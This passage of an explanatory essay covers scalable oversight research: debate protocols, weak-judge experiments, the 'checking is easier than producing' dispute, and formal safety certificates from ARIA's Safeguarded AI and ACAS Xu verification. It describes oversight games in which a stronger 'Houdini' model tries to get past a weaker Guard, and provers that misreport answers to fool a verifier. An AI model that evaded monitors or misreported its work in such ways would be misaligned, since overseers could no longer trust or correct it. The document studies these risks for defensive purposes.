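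The protocol therefore protects against obfuscated arguments by rejecting some honest ones. It can't distinguish a false argument from a true one that depends on every step being correct, so it rejects both. Barnes and Christiano had wanted a way to tell them apart. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of the true arguments it rejects, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

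Three other limits matter in practice:

- **The bound on the estimator's work grows very fast.** It includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. For ten claims this is about a billion.
- **The theorem doesn't show how to train the estimator.** The construction in the proof needs to know the true answers, so nobody can run it.
- **The estimator must be able to draw on the prover's abilities.** The human judge can be much weaker than the prover, but the estimator can't.

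The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error.

### Doing without the second prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of which must be truthful. They returned to a single prover and looked for claims based on human judgment that it could still prove. Earlier work had shown that this is not possible for every such claim, because a claim may depend on all of a person's answers, and the verifier would then have to check each one.

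They proved that it is possible if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the answers change. If changing 1% of the answers couldn't affect the result, the prover would have to misreport more than 1% of them to produce a false result. A random check of 300 answers has a 95% chance of catching at least one misreported answer. The full protocol also makes the prover commit to its answers early, so it can't change them after learning which ones the verifier will check.

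Chen and colleagues think that results based on human judgment should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes. That seems right for a review of hundreds of studies, but it fits much less well with their opening example, a long legal contract. The 2023 debate paper uses the same example and mentions that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions. One bad clause can ruin a contract, so a check that tolerates errors in 1% of the clauses could miss the one that matters.

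### Experiments with weaker judges

The theorems assume ideal play, so only experiments can show how well real judges perform. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the less capable model, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. The researchers had models play both roles against one another and gave each model a separate Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role. A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11.

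They then measured how skill at each game depends on general ability. In their model, skill is flat at first, then rises in a straight line, then levels off. A shallower rise helps a weak Guard considerably. If both players' scores rise only half as fast as their general ability, a 400-point gap in ability becomes a 200-point gap in the game, and the Guard wins 24% of the time instead of 9%.

The four games were debate, the bluffing game Mafia, a contest over back doors hidden in code, and wargames. The researchers used the results to estimate how well nested oversight, in which each system supervises one somewhat stronger than itself, would work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but that success rates in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger. Errors also add up over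 successive steps of supervision. If each of five steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

The 2026 paper found that debate helped when used to assign rewards in training. A weaker model judged a stronger model's answer without help, after hearing from one adviser, or after a debate with a critic.

The effect of debate varies with the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers recorded judges' beliefs before each debate to avoid crediting debate with what the judges already knew. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. In one comparison of AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.068). The researchers also report that the benefit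 to people carried over to related topics, but the p-value is 1.0, so the result is no evidence of this.

Very weak judges may do better when the AI systems cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% but made two stronger judges' results 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can learn something from the conflict. These figures come from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers left out a second pair because its judges didn't differ significantly in ability.

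Presentation can also affect the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) kept each speaker's evidence and conclusion fixed and changed only the style in which the speaker connected them. A sound verifier would give the same verdict whatever the style. The paper concludes that biases compromise debate, which is a problem because the method uses the judge's verdicts, including mistaken ones, as the training signal.

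### Is checking easier than producing?

This research is part of a broader dispute about whether people can check work they couldn't have done themselves. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for optimism in a 2022 post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He called it a very general principle and applied it to alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. If the principle holds for alignment research, people could hand much of that research to AI and judge the results.

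Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of such plans, has argued that people can't tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, and couldn't verify an AI's plan for an action big enough to make the world safe. Paul Christiano, who co-invented debate, replied that this was probably wrong and certainly overconfident, because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development.

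John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks his picture of AI differs from Christiano's mostly because they disagree about how easy checking is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano considers checking generally easy, as well as easier than producing. But if producing something is almost impossible, checking it could be easier and still be too hard.

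Computer science has examples in which checking is easier than finding, and examples of the reverse. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, give a precise sense in which finding true statements about a program is harder than checking supplied ones. But it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, and no method can decide for every program whether it will. The familiar puzzles whose solutions are easy to check are weak evidence about problems in general, because they belong to NP, a class defined by that property.

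In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike also discusses counterexamples, noting that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. A member of the audience pointed out that digital signatures, by contrast, are very hard to forge but anyone can verify them. Leike claims only that checking is easier for the things we care about, including academic research.

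A reviewer who can reject work has an easier job than these counterexamples suggest. Someone who needs a program that stops doesn't have to be able to decide whether every program stops. They can reject any program that comes without a proof and ask for another. A dishonest seller will look for a faulty program that gets past the reviewer, but a sound proof checker won't accept a proof that such a program stops. Prover-estimator debate relies on the same option when it rejects fragile arguments.

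Refusing helps only if the reviewer knows what to ask for. Opus proved that its date form met its own specification, but the fix was still wrong. In alignment research, the properties that matter most may be ones nobody has managed to write down, a concern close to Wentworth's. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* takes a position between the two camps, arguing that some parts of the field are easier to evaluate than others. A reviewer can rerun an experiment, but has no comparable way to test an argument about the behavior of a system more capable than any yet built.

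## Certifying designs that act in the physical world

Someone who needs a program that stops can insist on a proof and rely on a sound checker to verify it, but a proof that a drone won't crash also depends on facts about wind, sensors and other aircraft. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting those facts into a mathematical model and proving safety within it. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to build the tools for this.

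### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts:

- **The world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **The safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **The verifier** provides a guarantee, ideally with a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

People need a world model to write requirements about the effects of an AI system's outputs, such as "never come within 500 feet of another aircraft". Without one, they can only write requirements about the outputs themselves, such as "never command a turn sharper than three degrees a second".

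Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, through models that human experts have fully audited, to simplified descriptions with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics. The last of these "remain challenging to construct", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

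### A certificate for a drone

Let x be a drone's sideways distance from its planned path in metres, positive to the left and negative to the right. Each second its controller halves that distance and the wind pushes it by some amount w. The world model is

x(next) = 0.5x + w, with w between −1 and 1.

The specification is that x must stay between −2 and 2. That range can also serve as the certificate. If the drone starts inside it, a checker only has to confirm that no single step leads out. In the worst case, the drone is 2 metres from the path and the wind pushes it outwards by 1 metre, so its next distance is 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 metres. The drone therefore stays in the range however long it flies. The checker would reject the same argument for a range of 1.9 metres, because one step could take the drone from 1.9 metres to 0.5 × 1.9 + 1 = 1.95 metres.

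Suppose the real wind can push the drone by 1.2 metres. A drone that starts on its path could be 1.2 metres away from it after one second, 1.8 after two and 2.1 after three. If the wind kept up, the distance would approach 2.4 metres. The arithmetic in the certificate is still right, but the guarantee fails because the world model's figure for the wind was too low.

Such errors can be more dangerous when an AI optimises the design. Suppose strong corrections drain the battery, so the AI looks for the weakest correction that passes the check. It will choose exactly 0.5, because a correction that left 60% of the distance each second could take the drone to 0.6 × 2 + 1 = 2.2 metres. This design has no margin, so any wind stronger than the model allows can push the drone out of the safe range.

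### What AI would search for and people would read

Most real systems have too many interacting variables for anyone to find a certificate by hand. The programme's original plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), relied on certifying algorithms, which supply evidence with each answer. Powerful AI systems would help experts build the model and specification, train a controller that is easy to verify, and search for a certificate. A small, formally verified program would then check the certificate. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper" because it would let an AI system act only within limits that people had agreed on.

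Several kinds of certificate could work. A barrier certificate describes a boundary that the system cannot cross. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that falls as the system settles, as a pendulum's energy does when friction slows it. When disturbances are random, a function whose value does not rise on average can put an upper limit on the probability of failure.

In the 2026 edition of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests training neural networks to represent such functions when they are too complicated to write down. The checker must then confirm that the network has the required property in every relevant state. This takes far more work than the drone's one line of arithmetic, but Ammann expects it to remain much less work than finding the certificate.

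Nobody would need to read the controller or the proof. Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit the world model, and Ammann wants tools to help them find edge cases and hidden assumptions. For the drone, the audit would cover one equation and two limits, 1 on the wind and 2 on the distance.

Someone can read those in a minute, but only wind measurements can show whether the limit of 1 is right. In the software and mathematics cases, reviewers had to compare a formal statement with what people meant. Here they must also compare it with the physical world, which adds the cost of experiments.

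### What ARIA funded and what it changed

ARIA planned work on tools, machine learning and applications. Its list of *Safeguarded AI* projects includes 22 on the theory behind a common modelling language. ARIA also planned to spend £14.2 million on three to six teams to build the software and its human interface, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Nine teams were to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

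In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million, and moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple, then programme director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities, which made a dedicated machine-learning team seem much less valuable. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants.

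ARIA later dropped its second call for applications that control physical equipment but let the existing projects finish. One of its teams, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and the main applications are now in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million between them, that will test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

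ARIA's main reason for these changes was the speed of AI progress. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. Neither reason implies that certifying physical systems had proved impossible. But ARIA originally planned to finish with an organisation using a certified system in practice, and the cancelled call was meant to lead to that. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and in December 2026 ARIA was still building and testing the toolkit.

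### Neural networks that keep aircraft apart

Researchers outside the programme have already tried to verify a complete system with a learned controller. The system, ACAS Xu, tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its original design used lookup tables of more than two gigabytes, too large for older aircraft electronics. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a proposed replacement made of 45 small neural networks, which together take up about three megabytes.

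Much of the early work proved facts about a single output, such as that the networks command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that such proofs don't show that the aircraft will miss each other, because the networks give new advice every second and each turn changes their next inputs.

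Bak and Tran therefore worked backwards from collisions:

1. They divided all the situations that count as a near collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same height, into small regions.
2. For each region, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier situations and kept the ones where the networks' advice would have led to the region.
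4. They repeated this until no earlier situation remained, or until they reached one where the aircraft were still out of range, about ten nautical miles apart.

A path that reaches back to the edge of the range is a way the system can fail. To keep the number of cases finite, the system was modified to round positions, headings and speeds before running the networks.

They also generously assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed advice instantly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. (Cook had found similar assumptions in the collision-avoidance software he examined for Amazon.) Even so, Bak and Tran found collisions, including some in the original system without rounding.

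Bak and Tran were able to prove the rounded version safe under stricter limits on the aircraft's own speed. Their proof still has a gap, because they checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at the highest speeds the full system allows, 1,200 feet per second each, get 2,400 feet closer each second and could pass through the danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran mention standard methods for covering such gaps.

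*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), by contrast, reports safety proofs for two simplified systems based on early versions of the same family.

These networks are tiny by current standards. Each has six layers of 50 neurons, so all 45 have roughly 600,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. A model with three billion would be about 5,000 times as large as the 45 networks combined.

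Bak and Tran's method partly avoids this limit because it only runs the networks and doesn't analyse their internals. But it needs a small number of inputs, so it suits a controller that receives distances and speeds, not one that interprets images. Five measurements rounded to 100 values each have 10 billion combinations, while a camera image with 1,000 black-or-white pixels has about 10³⁰¹.

### When the model is the weak part

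Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This gave them confidence that bugs wouldn't cause a failure, but it didn't guarantee that a transistor would work or that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, which would leave about 80% even if the software were perfect.

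Biology is even harder. In 2022 researchers simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so Dickson sees no prospect of proving a DNA sequence harmless by simulating what it does to a person. Even a perfect simulation would need detailed measurements of that person's body to start from. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality.

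Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be reliable without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that could happen. The drone's designers could assume pushes of up to 1.5 metres, which would give a safe range of 3 metres instead of 2. But if there were a wall 2.5 metres from the path, the controller would no longer pass. To pass, it would have to leave at most 40% of the drone's distance from the path each second, since 0.4 × 2.5 + 1.5 = 2.5. Caution reduces performance, and a sufficiently cautious model rules out every useful design.

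For DNA, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting the sequence if so. This is much easier than simulating a body, though it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Dickson points out that viruses aren't the only danger, since someone could use gene editing to insert harmful DNA directly into a cell. The rule also depends on predicting how proteins interact, which requires another biological model that needs testing.

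The same approach can cover human behaviour if the model includes every action a person might take. A model for a driverless car could let each pedestrian run in any direction at any moment, but a car that had to be safe in all those cases could hardly drive past a busy pavement. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could put such limits on human psychology. Ammann doesn't recommend the method for chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

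### Probabilities and backup controllers

Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now the programme's science and technology lead, replied that the specification can instead set a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe in the model will stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

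If the drone's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each second, the guarantee is 99.6% for an hour and 92% for a day. To be 95% confident that the chance is that low, testers would need about three million seconds of flight, or 35 days, without once finding the model wrong. That assumes each second is an independent test, but gusts tend to come together, so the testing would probably need to last longer.

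The result would also apply only to similar conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point about road tests of driverless cars, since human drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to these cars.

Another safeguard is to check the model while the system runs. A monitor on the drone can calculate each push by subtracting half the old distance from the new one. In the earlier example, it would detect the 1.2-metre push after the first second, two seconds before the drone left its safe range. It could then switch to a backup controller that uses more battery but cuts the distance to a quarter each second. The backup keeps the drone within 2 metres for pushes of up to 1.5 metres, because 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2. A single push of 3 metres would still move the drone out of its safe range under either controller.

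Ammann describes a version of this arrangement that doesn't require a proof that the main controller is safe. Before each action, the system checks whether the backup could still recover over the next couple of steps, and switches to the backup if it couldn't. The main controller can therefore be a large neural network, provided that the backup and the model of what the backup can do are sound.

The drone's guarantee depends on the wind, so it still needs monitoring, and the certificate shows which condition to monitor. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of Ammann's post calls monitoring an excellent idea but says a real guarantee would make it pointless, which is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed".

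### Starting where the science is good

The proponents also want to start with narrow, well-understood problems. Two of Dalrymple's criteria are that the science is "known in principle" and that small errors in measuring the starting conditions don't make the predictions unreliable. Power grids and supply chains often meet these criteria.

Better models have helped make bridges much safer. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate is now below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues credit a better theoretical understanding of engineering for the improvement. But engineers also had more than a century to find out where their models failed, whereas a new material designed by AI has no history of use.

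Dalrymple and colleagues' broadest reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are useful when someone can test them, as with the wind. They are much less useful for the long-term effects of a new virus, because nobody can safely run the experiment.

Even a good model may not describe the user's particular machine, which could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. The same problem will arise with Hickey's chip when it comes back from the factory. Ammann suggests using cryptography to link a certificate to a device, along with tamper-resistant hardware. Dickson expects that people would also have to inspect the machines continuously.

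### Certificates of compliance

Some decisions need only a limited guarantee that an AI system followed a rule. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes "proof-carrying output" for these cases. An authority publishes a rule as a test φ that a computer can evaluate. An AI's answer y to inputs x complies if φ(x, y) = 1. The AI supplies a proof of this with its answer, and an independent program checks the proof.

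Before acting on the answer, the user also makes a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof and the time, and stores the commitment in a record that nobody can alter. An auditor can later confirm which answer the user relied on and which version of the checker accepted it.

Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, driverless cars and recommendations. A tax certificate can show that the amount follows from the declared income under the published rules, but not that the income is genuine. A certificate for a car can show that a series of speeds and distances obeys a traffic rule, but not that the sensors measured them correctly. The method also does not cover ordinary prose or whether the rule itself is right.

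The same division applies to other designs:

| Design | What a program can check cheaply now | What still needs measurements or experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Daily plan for power stations | Supply meets the forecast demand within the stated limits of each line | Actual demand, and the real limits of the lines |
| Controller with a few variables and known physics | A supplied certificate keeps it safe in the model | Disturbances, sensor errors and delays |
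| Small neural controller with few inputs | Simple facts about single outputs (checking the whole system takes much more computing) | The same, and how other vehicles and people behave |
| Order for synthetic DNA | The sequence isn't on a list of known dangerous ones | Whether an unlisted sequence is harmful |
| New drug or material | The design follows stated rules about its composition or shape | Toxicity, strength and wear |

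Quick checks are useful even for drugs and materials, because they can reject designs that break a known rule before anyone makes them. They don't make the remaining experiments faster, so if an AI proposes thousands of designs a day that pass the checks, most will have to wait for laboratory testing.
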